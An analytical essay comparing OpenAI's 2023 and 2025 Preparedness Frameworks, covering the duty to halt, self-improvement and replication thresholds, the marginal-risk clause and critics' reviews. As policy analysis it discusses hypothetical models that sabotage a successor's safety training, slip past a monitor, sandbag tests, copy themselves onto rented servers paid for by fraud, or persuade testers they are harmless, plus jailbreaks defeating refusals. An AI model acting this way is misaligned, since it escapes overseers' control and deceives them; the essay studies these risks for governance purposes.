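OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" because it can rerun them for every new model, and it calls their preset scores "indicative thresholds." The tests are supposed to have high precision and high recall, meaning they should raise few false alarms and miss few dangerous models.

In its December 2025 safety report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI listed four tests for self-improvement. It had already used two of them, reproducing employees' code changes and entering machine-learning competitions, to test model autonomy. The others were PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI research, and OPQA, a set of questions about problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. In all four, the model works through tasks by itself. None measures how much more a researcher gets done with the model's help, so OpenAI still has to infer from the scores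 whether a model reaches the High threshold.

OpenAI staff also use the Capabilities Report, which replaced the Preparedness Scorecard, to note anything that should change how the Safety Advisory Group interprets the scores. One example would be the apparent confusion over tools behind o3-mini's score of zero.

The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deep dive first. A trial comparing OpenAI researchers working with and without the model would match the definition of the High threshold much more closely than the automated tests do. The group could ask for such a trial, but the framework doesn't require it to.

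Leaving the finding to the group's judgement is reasonable when the tests are only rough proxies, but it also gives the group a lot of freedom. That freedom is greatest near the Critical threshold, where OpenAI doesn't name a test for a superhuman research scientist and lets the group decide when a model's scores call for a deep dive.

If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. Smaller models derived from a model below the High threshold normally need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly.

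Version 2 also has no Low or Medium ratings. OpenAI removed them because they had played no part in its operations. That is fair as far as the rules go, since neither rating restricted what OpenAI could do with a model. But when OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, outsiders could see that it thought the risk had grown. Now every model below High gets the same rating. The first were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reported at their launch that its Safety Advisory Group had found them below High in all three Tracked Categories. Readers who want to know how close such a model came to High have to work it out from the published test scores, and the framework doesn't include the indicative thresholds to compare them with.

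## What changed in the duty to halt

Both versions of the framework can require OpenAI to stop developing a model, but the conditions for stopping and for starting again are different.

| Point | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at Critical | The model reaches Critical before mitigation, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | The model reaches Critical; a forecast triggers extra safeguards |
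| Condition for further development | A post-mitigation score of High or below | Table of Tracked Categories: OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Section 4.2: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
| Work allowed during a halt | Safety-enhancing development | No stated exception |
| Misalignment at Critical | Dependable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks unless told to | An approach that is robust to misalignment |
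| Release of a High model | Only with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below | Only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but the self-improvement row lists only security controls |
| Replication and escape | Critical, so the limit on development applies | No duty to halt of their own |
| A competitor with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on three conditions |
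| Expected revisions | OpenAI expects to refine its thresholds | OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical |

In an appendix to the 2025 framework, OpenAI lists twelve key changes from the first version. None mentions halting development. The closest is the addition of "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", the table column that now contains the instruction to halt.

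### Specifying safeguards and having them work

In 2023, OpenAI could continue only if it got a particular result, a post-mitigation score of High or below.

In the 2025 table, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could do this by writing down what the safeguards are and what they have to achieve, before building any of them.

Suppose a model can do all of OpenAI's research, and the main worry is that it will sabotage the safety training of its successor. OpenAI specifies a monitor, a second AI system that reads everything the model does and stops it if something looks wrong. The specification requires the monitor to catch 99 of every 100 sabotage attempts. Engineers build it, and a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tests it with a model trained to attempt sabotage. The monitor catches 800 of 1,000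 attempts, so OpenAI still doesn't have a safeguard that meets the standard, though it has specified one that would. Going by the table alone, the halt ended when OpenAI finished the specification, before anyone had run the test.

Section 4.2 closes much of this gap by requiring that Critical systems also have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". A monitor that misses one attempt in five probably doesn't meet that requirement.

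The two provisions fit together if they apply one after the other. OpenAI halts development until it has specified the safeguards it needs, and after that it can develop the model only with safeguards that work. This seems the better reading, because section 4.2 has no exception for models whose safeguards have only been specified. The table is more specific, which is an argument for letting it settle when work can resume, but OpenAI describes its entries as guidelines, while section 4.2 is a requirement.

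Even on the stricter reading, Section 4.2 gives no consequence for a failed test, whereas in 2023 the stated consequence was no further development. The options it gives the Safety Advisory Group all concern a proposed deployment, and OpenAI describes no equivalent decision for a Critical model that is still in development. Readers have to infer that if OpenAI can't develop a Critical model without sufficient safeguards, it must stop when it lacks them.

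OpenAI also changed how it judges whether safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 framework, it would rerun the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, so only safeguards that changed the score counted. The monitor in the example might not have counted, even if it caught every attempt at sabotage, because the monitored model could still do research on its own. In 2025, OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" and switched to assessing how well each safeguard works, so the monitor can now count in full. The new standard is less definite, however, because the advisory group must decide what "sufficiently" means, whereas the 2023 framework defined a High score in advance.

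### When a halt starts and what it stops

Under the 2023 framework, a forecast that a model would reach Critical was enough to stop a training run, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity example. The 2025 framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but the instruction to halt appears only beside the Critical threshold. On a literal reading, OpenAI could therefore continue training a model that it expected to reach Critical, provided it added safeguards, and would have to halt only when the model reached that threshold.

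The 2025 halt is broader in one respect, because OpenAI dropped the exception for safety-enhancing development. Under a literal reading, a halt would stop even training meant to make the model safer. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since it would have to work on the model to find out which safeguards are effective.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI could use a halted model to build a different one. This matters for self-improvement because a Critical research model is dangerous mainly for what it could help create. The 2023 limit applied to the model that had scored Critical, so OpenAI could arguably have stopped training that model and used it to design the next one. The deployment rule wouldn't have prevented this, since it covered only external release. But OpenAI promised that during a halt it would focus "as a company" on solving the safety problem. Using an unsafe model to design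 its successor would be hard to reconcile with that promise, or with the condition that any work on capabilities had to be safe.

The 2025 framework has no such company-wide promise. OpenAI says to "halt further development" but doesn't specify what it would stop developing. The heading of Section 4.4, "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", suggests that OpenAI also had internal use in mind, but the paragraphs below it impose requirements only on development.

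### The update OpenAI expected to make first

OpenAI mentions in section 4.4 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which helps explain the word "specified". OpenAI had no standard for Critical safeguards yet, and the update was the obvious place to put one.

If the update came in time, OpenAI would already have specified its safeguards when the first Critical model arrived. The condition in the table would then be met from the start, so the table would not require a halt. On this reading, the halt is a backstop in case a model reaches Critical before the update comes. The requirement in section 4.2 would apply either way.

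But OpenAI only said that it expected to follow this order, and didn't promise to hold a model back until the update was ready. The 2023 framework already contained the condition for continuing development at Critical, so it didn't depend on a later revision in the same way.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI seems to have developed a Critical model before it revised the framework. It determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, its announcement linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

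### Releasing a High model

Under the 2023 deployment rule, if a coding agent reached High for autonomy, OpenAI had to make the released version worse at machine-learning work or keep the agent in-house.

One possible way around this was to release a model only to trusted parties, which OpenAI suggested might count as an effective mitigation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's scoring method, because limiting who can use a model doesn't change how it performs on a coding test.

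In 2025, OpenAI wrote that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, so it can sell a model rated High without limiting the model's research ability. If the self-improvement row is read narrowly, OpenAI needs only good security before release. If it is read broadly, OpenAI must also meet the general rule that safeguards sufficiently minimise "the associated risk of severe harm".

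Under the broad reading, it is hard to say what that risk is. OpenAI names more frequent terrorist attacks in the biology row and a larger volume of cyberattacks in the cybersecurity row. It names no harm in the High row for self-improvement, and safeguards can't minimise a risk that nobody has identified. A defender of the broad reading could reply that the risk need not be named in the table, because OpenAI also commits to identifying the plausible ways a severe harm could come about in each proposed deployment. For instance, a customer might use the model to build a dangerous system with no safeguards.

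The narrow reading seems to exempt one category from a general rule that OpenAI stated for every High model and repeated in an appendix. One answer to this objection is that OpenAI exempted nothing, because security controls are the safeguard for this category. In section 4.4, OpenAI uses "safeguards" to cover both safety and security controls, which fits this answer. But elsewhere, including in the Critical rows, it lists safeguards and security controls separately.

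The broad reading also depends on what "deployed" means. In 2023 the word covered only external release. In 2025, OpenAI includes "significant agents deployed only internally" among its examples of covered deployments. If the word has the same meaning in the general rule, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before its own researchers use a High model, a stricter requirement than the 2023 rule. The self-improvement row doesn't settle the question because it mentions neither internal nor external deployment.

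### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's duties in 2023 were the same whatever its competitors did. The marginal-risk clause, in section 4.3 of the 2025 framework, makes them partly dependent on other companies. It applies if another frontier developer produces a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't have safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it can adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

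- it judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The argument is clearest in biology. Suppose a rival gives away a model that will guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Anyone OpenAI's model refuses can now use the rival's instead, so OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate scientists. OpenAI might be able to relax its refusals a little without adding much danger.

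This reasoning doesn't apply well to self-improvement. If a rival automates its research with poor monitoring, OpenAI doesn't become any safer by doing the same. Suppose each company that did this had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its system. The chance of a disaster would be 5% with one company and almost 10% with two. OpenAI would struggle to meet the first condition in such a case.

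OpenAI would also struggle to confirm the facts. The clause covers a system that another company has developed but not released, although OpenAI mentioned only releases when it announced the new version. A rival might never release its best research model, and outsiders would know little about the model or its safeguards.

The clause could shorten a halt, although it doesn't mention the duty to halt. A halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and the clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards that we require", including at Critical. If OpenAI lowered the standard, it could specify safeguards that meet it sooner. It would still have to specify safeguards before the halt ended and keep them stricter than the rival's.

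Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions through its safeguard reviews. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from models that other companies have deployed. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this part of the review, so a rival's release could make the group more willing to accept a given set of safeguards without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

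### Two models under both texts

Two hypothetical models show how much the duty to halt depends on the version of the framework. Model A can do AI research unaided, about as well as a typical OpenAI researcher. Given a goal and chips, it takes four months to find a training method that halves the computing power needed, and runs the experiments that confirm it. Model B can, without help, rent servers, copy itself onto them and pay for them with freelance translation work, but it can't do research.

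#### The 2023 framework

Both models are Critical before mitigation. For each, OpenAI needs tight security against theft, reliable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks without being told to, and enough mitigations to bring the score down to High or below. Until it has those mitigations, it must stop all development except safety work.

OpenAI might limit model A's computing power and have a person approve every experiment. If A can no longer do fully autonomous research under these limits, its score falls to High. OpenAI can then keep developing A and use it internally, but can't release it.

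OpenAI might cut off model B's access to money and the open internet. The 2023 scale has no High level for replication, so if B can no longer support itself, its score drops from Critical to Medium or lower. OpenAI could then release B as well, as long as customers got only the version without that access. A small difference in how well the mitigations work would decide whether OpenAI had to stop developing B or could sell it.

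#### The 2025 framework

Model A is probably High in self-improvement, since a competent researcher that OpenAI can copy would help its staff at least as much as giving each of them an engineer. It's less clear whether A is Critical. OpenAI equates Critical with fully automated AI research, which A can do in the ordinary sense, but then defines Critical by two indicators that A doesn't meet. A is not a superhuman scientist, and one efficiency gain in four months doesn't establish that research is moving at five times the 2024 pace.

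If the indicators determine whether A is Critical, OpenAI has no duty to halt. It needs High-standard security for A and, on the broad reading, sufficient safeguards before deployment. It can also run a thousand copies of A at once. If those copies produced a new generation of models every four weeks for several months, A would meet the lagging indicator and become Critical, even though it had not changed. OpenAI would then have to halt unless it had already specified its Critical safeguards. Any further development would require safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk.

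Model B doesn't trigger a halt. Because it supports itself legally, it doesn't even meet OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation. If B is also below High in all three Tracked Categories, the advisory group can recommend taking no further action, and OpenAI can release it. OpenAI could still hold B back, but the framework wouldn't require it to.

Suppose instead that B pays for its servers with fraud, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and still uses no ability from a Tracked Category. B now meets the definition, and OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category. Someone would have to write a threat model and thresholds, and the advisory group would have to approve the threat model. OpenAI sets no deadline for this and doesn't say that work on B must stop in the meantime, though it has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks that might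 speed up the process. A duty to halt would arise only if the new category had a Critical threshold and B met it.

A model that can keep itself running on rented servers would probably also be fairly good at hacking. If B were High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would need the safeguards it requires for that category. If B could also break out of OpenAI's own servers, that ability alone would have made it Critical under the 2023 framework. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would have to halt only if B's hacking ability reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires much more than one successful escape.

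## The case that the rewrite made the framework clearer and easier to apply

OpenAI rewrote the framework because it expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon. It said its models before April 2025 had been safe to release even without safeguards, because they weren't good enough to cause severe harm in areas such as biology and hacking. A policy for that period mainly had to measure capabilities. OpenAI now thought it was "on the cusp" of systems that could do new science and act more independently, and that it would need reliable safeguards, which would take planning across the whole company to build.

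A vague risk category does little harm while every model is far below its threshold. But once a rating can delay a product or stop a training run, staff need to know what they are testing for and what the result requires them to do. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

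### The five criteria

In 2023, OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. The 2025 version uses five criteria, which draw partly on a framework from Meta, to justify including or excluding each capability. Anyone who disagrees with a choice can say which criterion they think OpenAI got wrong.

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm. A general fear that a clever model might do something terrible would not qualify. In biology, for example, the model might help a novice fix a failed laboratory step, and the novice might then make and release a pathogen.

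A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or borrow a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. A school biology exam wouldn't be good enough, because a model could pass it and still be unable to help someone whose cell culture has died.

Severity, the third criterion, refers to the framework's own definition of severe harm.

A harm is "net new" if it goes beyond what people could do without advanced AI, for example with the tools of 2021. Old harms can still qualify if AI makes them much cheaper or lets new people cause them. Terrorists have used chemical weapons before, but an amateur who could make them with a chatbot's help would be a new kind of attacker.

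The last criterion, that the harm is instantaneous or irremediable, excludes damage that society could notice and correct in time. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz attacks how OpenAI used this criterion but accepts its logic. He writes that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, even imperfectly, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework.

OpenAI used the criteria to remove persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) cites an anonymous safety researcher who thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service. The researcher considered persuasion harder to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Other experts objected strongly. But the dispute was at least about stated criteria, which the 2023 framework didn't have.

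### Why self-improvement qualified and replication did not

OpenAI called self-improvement a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. AI capabilities could accelerate rapidly, and the acceleration would be hard to track and its consequences hard to predict.

The risk from AI self-improvement might be new because, without AI systems that do research, a company can speed up its research only as fast as it can hire people, buy computers and improve its tools. The damage might also be impossible to undo. If a model discovers a much better training method and the method leaks, rivals can keep using it even after the model is deleted.

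OpenAI also argued that self-improvement needs its own tests. A model could excel in machine-learning competitions and still be very bad at keeping a rented server running. Under the 2023 scale, engineers couldn't have known from a Critical rating alone whether to restrict the model's experiments or its access to money. Mowshowitz opposed moving replication and long-range autonomy out of the Tracked Categories, but he agreed that it made sense to treat them as distinct threats.

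OpenAI called the threat models for those two immature but didn't say which of the five criteria each one failed, so readers have to work out the argument themselves.

Long-range autonomy does no damage by itself. A model that can work unsupervised for a month might only do bookkeeping. The danger comes from combining autonomy with an ability such as hacking, which OpenAI already tracks. This is a decent argument, but it is a little too broad. AI research does no direct damage either, so the same reasoning would count against tracking AI self-improvement.

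Replication seems to meet some of the criteria easily. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, but they couldn't earn money to pay for their servers or think of new ways to avoid a shutdown. Copies of a model on servers in many countries would also be hard to remove. Severity is harder to show. A model that supports itself with translation work harms nobody, so OpenAI would need to explain how such a model could go on to cause thousands of deaths. If it would do so through cyberattacks, the cybersecurity category may already cover it.

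The definition of replication seems to exclude such a route. Mowshowitz first read it that way, but says he has been assured that this wasn't the intended meaning.

Agarwal described the evidence in the new research areas as "very much early glimmers" that OpenAI wanted to understand. The company promised to develop threat models and tests for these areas and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Goldman and Kahn report that several experts praised the clearer risk categories and the stronger emphasis on emerging threats, including autonomous replication and evasion of safeguards. The praise makes sense for evasion of safeguards, which had no category of its own in 2023, but is odd for replication, which was already enough for a Critical rating.

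### Two levels, each with consequences

In 2023, OpenAI argued that grading risk on four levels would help it prepare for growing threats in advance. By 2025, it had concluded that it did not use the two lowest levels, Low and Medium, in carrying out the policy.

Dropping the Low and Medium levels saved some work. For Operator, OpenAI had to decide what success rates on three tasks would separate Low from Medium, even though it could have released the agent at either level. OpenAI presented the two remaining thresholds as clearer because each leads to specific commitments. Mowshowitz accepted that any decent model would be at least Medium by the time of the rewrite, but he regretted losing the lower levels as a way of thinking about how dangerous a model was.

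### Judging the safeguards themselves

OpenAI's case is strongest on the post-mitigation score. OpenAI said its old method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model was flawed, but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman, who had found the first version of the framework underspecified, explains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that safeguards usually work if someone simply asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals.

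Suppose a safeguarded model refuses all 500 questions in a test on biological weapons, so its score drops to zero. Then someone posts a jailbreak online, and anyone who copies it can get the answers. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would also look for the worst case after mitigation, so a careful tester would have tried jailbreaks. But a single score still couldn't show how much effort the jailbreak took or whether OpenAI would have caught the person using it.

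Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can assess each safeguard directly. It might measure how many accounts a red team can open without detection, or how quickly OpenAI staff can fix a known jailbreak. Stein-Perlman called the old approach to misuse "deeply confused" and said the new one avoids the problem, though he found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would consider enough.

Self-improvement benefits less from this change. Most of the misuse measures are meant to stop an outsider from getting a dangerous answer, and the High row for self-improvement doesn't require the measures against a misaligned model.

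### Testing more often and in more places

OpenAI also wanted automated tests it could run quickly on every model, because advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It kept the slower deep dives to check that the automated tests measured the right things. Mowshowitz thought automation was inevitable given the number of tests, but wanted deep dives whenever there was any doubt about the result.

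Stein-Perlman approved of the wider scope, including its coverage of powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use. He also thought the treatment of misalignment during internal use was much better than the 2023 framework's single sentence on alignment, even though only the cybersecurity category clearly triggered the new treatment.

The scope also covers significant changes to a model's conditions of use. If OpenAI releases a model's weights, for example, anyone can train away its refusals, so OpenAI has to replace its earlier assessment.

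Some commentators approved of the rewrite's candour. In 2023 OpenAI had promised that independent auditors would check its scores, but Stein-Perlman says it ignored that promise. He called the new wording, which leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's judgement, "weaker but more honest". Mowshowitz also gave OpenAI credit for being clear about how little the document committed it to. This advantage is modest, but outsiders can plan more easily if OpenAI makes a weak promise than if it makes a strong one and doesn't keep it.

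All of these readers had reservations about the rewrite. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but said on X that he was happy overall to see the update. Mowshowitz considered the rewrite a step backwards on balance.

### The argument for flexibility

OpenAI called its first thresholds speculative when it wrote them. A strict rule based on a bad guess can stop harmless work and miss the real danger. The self-supporting translator is an example of harmless work that such a rule could stop, since it would have received as high a rating under the 2023 framework as a model that could automate AI research.

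The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the second. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on the training runs it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and the break-in happened during a test. If the 2025 framework had included a fixed list of activities to monitor, the list would probably have left out such tests. Because the framework had no such list, OpenAI could extend its monitoring within weeks without waiting for a new framework.

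But flexibility also allowed OpenAI to monitor too little in the first place. A rule requiring it to monitor every run with tools would have been expensive, but it would have covered the test. A company can set a minimum and remain free to do more. Uncertainty about the danger is a good reason to keep revising tests and safeguards, but a weaker reason to leave the minimum vague.

The law may supply part of that minimum. When OpenAI (2026) published its separate framework for legal requirements in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. A company can change its voluntary practices faster than a legislature can change a law.

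The other argument for flexibility, which underlies the marginal-risk clause, is that OpenAI's restraint may achieve little if a rival goes ahead with weak safeguards. Stein-Perlman approved of the clause, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz liked the requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly and also wanted OpenAI to name the rival.

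For self-improvement, the argument needs an extra step, because a second company automating its research normally adds to the risk. Suppose a rival will automate its research whatever OpenAI does, with a 10% chance of losing control, and OpenAI could automate its own with an independent 2% chance. Joining in would lower the total risk only if it cut the rival's risk to about 8% or less, perhaps because OpenAI developed safety methods that the rival then adopted. That could happen, but OpenAI would have to show that it was likely.

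OpenAI made a better version of the argument in November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared standards so that more careful developers don't fall behind. Limits on AI capability would change as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It said its own pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost". Shared standards would reduce that disadvantage without lowering safety, but would also leave each company less freedom to set its own rules.

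### Does a risk that is hard to measure deserve less scrutiny?

The best argument for the "measurable" criterion is that staff can't apply a threshold if they can't tell when a model has crossed it. They will either ignore it or stop work on a hunch. Before 2025, OpenAI had replication tests, such as renting a server, but no good account of what score would indicate severe danger.

Mowshowitz replied that the need for more research "doesn't make the risk go away". He wanted OpenAI to write High and Critical thresholds for the Research Categories anyway, judge models against them qualitatively, and treat a suspected High model as High. For replication, he suggested keeping the 2023 definition as Critical and defining High as the same ability with more human instruction, which would also have filled the gap between Medium and Critical in the old scale. He thought this was urgent because a report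 that week on RepliBench, a new benchmark for replication abilities, showed that models were getting close.

OpenAI's rule for sandbagging supports him, because under that rule poor measurement leads to a more cautious estimate of what the model can do. A defender could answer that a cautious estimate is useful only if there is a threshold to compare it with, and replication has none, but that is because OpenAI didn't write one.

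Self-improvement probably doesn't meet the measurability criterion much better either. OpenAI described the acceleration as hard to track, and it didn't mention measurability when it explained why the category qualified. It could fairly reply that it only has to measure the capability, and that it can test whether a model is good at research engineering without being able to track the acceleration that follows. But those tests are proxies, and the Safety Advisory Group makes the final finding by judgement. If that is acceptable for self-improvement, it should also be acceptable for replication.

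The lack of a reliable test is therefore a good reason not to let a score trigger a halt automatically, but a poor reason to have no threshold at all. OpenAI could have kept its 2023 sentence about survival and replication as a provisional threshold while it worked on a better one. It had started all its categories with thresholds it expected to refine.

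## The case that the rewrite weakened OpenAI's promises

Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman both reviewed the rewrite in detail and thought it clearer than the first version, but they complained that it committed OpenAI to less than it should, and in places to less than before. Mowshowitz, whose review came out on 2 May 2025, rejected the rewrite's assumptions that OpenAI needs to prepare only for dangers it can name and measure, and that several layers of ordinary safeguards will be enough at High and probably even at Critical.

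### Dangers that OpenAI can't name or measure

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm and assigns safeguards to each. Mowshowitz calls this approach "doomed", especially for autonomy and replication, because he thinks it works only while people can anticipate what models will do. A model smarter than its overseers may find a route that isn't on the list. For example, staff might prepare for a model that rents servers with stolen credit cards, but the model might instead persuade a contractor to run a copy of it.

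The 2023 framework also promised a search for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had identified yet. OpenAI dropped the term in 2025, and Mowshowitz objects that revising the framework once a risk becomes known defeats the purpose. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because he thought the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. He has a point. Nobody can write a test or a threshold for a risk that nobody has described, so the promise could at most have made staff keep looking.

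The critics also disagree about whether OpenAI should have dropped persuasion. Mowshowitz was "definitely not okay" with it. The 2023 framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI excluded persuasion under its criterion that harm be immediate or irremediable. He replies that people might never undo the damage, because the model would have persuaded them not to. Such a model could also convince its testers that it was harmless. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to drop the category, but still worried about manipulation. Mowshowitz's argument is convincing for a model at the old Critical level, but much weaker for election propaganda, the subject of most press coverage.

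Mowshowitz compares the old and new definitions of Critical for autonomy. He considers all three abilities in the 2023 definition well short of a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and thinks any of them would already be an emergency. The text supports him on the direction of the change, since replication no longer has a threshold and the research threshold is higher.

He also questions the baseline for the High threshold. OpenAI compares a model's help with what its researchers could do in 2024, when they already had AI tools for writing code. He thinks that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would have been very close to High by spring 2025. OpenAI does use the tools of 2021 as its baseline in biology. The later baseline for self-improvement leaves out several years of progress, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Still, this is hard to count as a weakening, because the 2023 definition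 of High had no baseline.

### Releasing a High model

Mowshowitz calls the new approach to dangerous models "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but soon afterwards he says it is "not a functional change". Both can be true, because he had lost a hope about what the old rule would turn out to mean rather than a written promise. In 2023, OpenAI could not release a model while the model was still rated High, but it didn't explain how it would lower the risk. One could still hope that, when OpenAI had to write its plan down, it would realise that ordinary safeguards weren't enough and that it had to remove the dangerous ability itself. The plan it wrote in 2025 consisted of ordinary safeguards.

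Press coverage made the change look bigger than it was. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. They left out that this limit applied to the risk remaining after mitigation.

The rewrite does change the rules for self-improvement, because OpenAI no longer has to weaken a coding agent rated High before selling it. Mowshowitz reads the new text as allowing OpenAI to sell access to anything short of a superhuman AI researcher, provided it protects the model against theft. He doubts that a company would give competitors access to a model approaching that level, for ordinary business reasons. But those reasons can change with the market, and the framework was supposed to apply regardless.

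Mowshowitz is most alarmed that OpenAI would respond to a model that undermines its safeguards by requiring stronger safeguards. He asks why anyone would consider releasing such a model. He accepts monitoring and containing an untrustworthy model as an extra layer of defence, but calls it "madness" as the main plan. This is a serious criticism of the 2025 framework, but it doesn't show that the 2023 version was stronger. The 2023 requirement for evidence of alignment didn't cover a deceptive model at the High level.

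### What counts as a good enough safeguard

Stein-Perlman calls the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in the subtitle of the newsletter copy of his post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He mainly objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that a safeguard works.

At High, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stein-Perlman points out that this would describe the goal at any level of danger, so the reader learns nothing about High in particular. If a red team got past OpenAI's refusals once in 10,000 attempts, a reader of the framework couldn't tell whether the safeguards were good enough, or whether they would still be good enough for a model ten times as dangerous.

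The problem is worse for safeguards against a misaligned model. Stein-Perlman thinks OpenAI relies too much on watching how a model behaves in tests, because a misaligned model could cause harm so rarely that tests would probably miss it. If a model sabotaged one in a million tasks at random, OpenAI would have about a 1% chance of seeing this in 10,000 test tasks. Over 100 million real tasks, the model would do it about 100 times. OpenAI can rule out a route to harm with a single claim, such as that the model has good values, so one misleading set of tests could leave that route open.

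He also criticizes the lack of a safety margin. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. If the threshold were a score of 60 and better tools could plausibly add 15 points, a cautious company would treat a model that scored 50 as having crossed it. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty but doesn't say how large a margin it adds.

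Stein-Perlman found it impossible to evaluate the security controls, which matter most for self-improvement, because they are mostly general principles, such as giving people no more access than they need. He wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expected to withstand, report its security incidents, and publish results such as a competent team trying a particular attack and failing. In a footnote to the newsletter copy, he also wished that internal use of a model rated High in self-improvement required safeguards against misalignment.

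Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and the framework's text supports him. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI still had not done so sixteen months later, when it was rewriting the framework.

### Promises missing from the change log

Mowshowitz warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's appendix of changes, because it is "incomplete". The list omits the change to the duty to halt. OpenAI introduces the list with "Key changes include", so it never claimed to list everything, but a company revising its own promises has more reason to point out the ones it has cut than the ones it has added.

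Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, found another omission. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question. In 2025, it mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do if it planned to release a model's weights. For other models, it promised to test a version that almost never refuses, using the best available tools. That test shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but fine-tuning can also teach a model skills it lacks, such as copying and pasting, which Operator did badly.

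In the 2025 text, OpenAI justifies the change by saying that testing should match the access an attacker would have, and a customer who can only send prompts can't retrain the model. This is a fair answer for biology but a poor one for self-improvement, where the most important user is OpenAI itself, whose researchers can train the model however they like.

Stein-Perlman says OpenAI had ignored its promise to test fine-tuned models. Dropping the promise therefore may not have changed much in practice, although it meant OpenAI was no longer breaking it.

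The promise to publish results also covers less of the old autonomy category. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to releasing its evaluations for each Tracked Category, but for Research Categories it promises only to summarize its findings where feasible. Stein-Perlman notes that this leaves out long-range autonomy, which may determine whether OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI still included tests of autonomy, deception and scheming in its report on o3 and o4-mini, but it could stop publishing such tests without breaking the commitment.

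Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were getting close to posing them. Replication fits her description fairly well. She also criticised the focus on "frontier" models. That same week, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

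### Reactions to the marginal-risk clause

Journalists paid more attention to the marginal-risk clause than to any of OpenAI's changes on autonomy. TechCrunch's *OpenAI says it may ‘adjust’ its safety requirements* (2025) put the clause in its headline, and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the change to growing pressure on AI companies to deploy models quickly.

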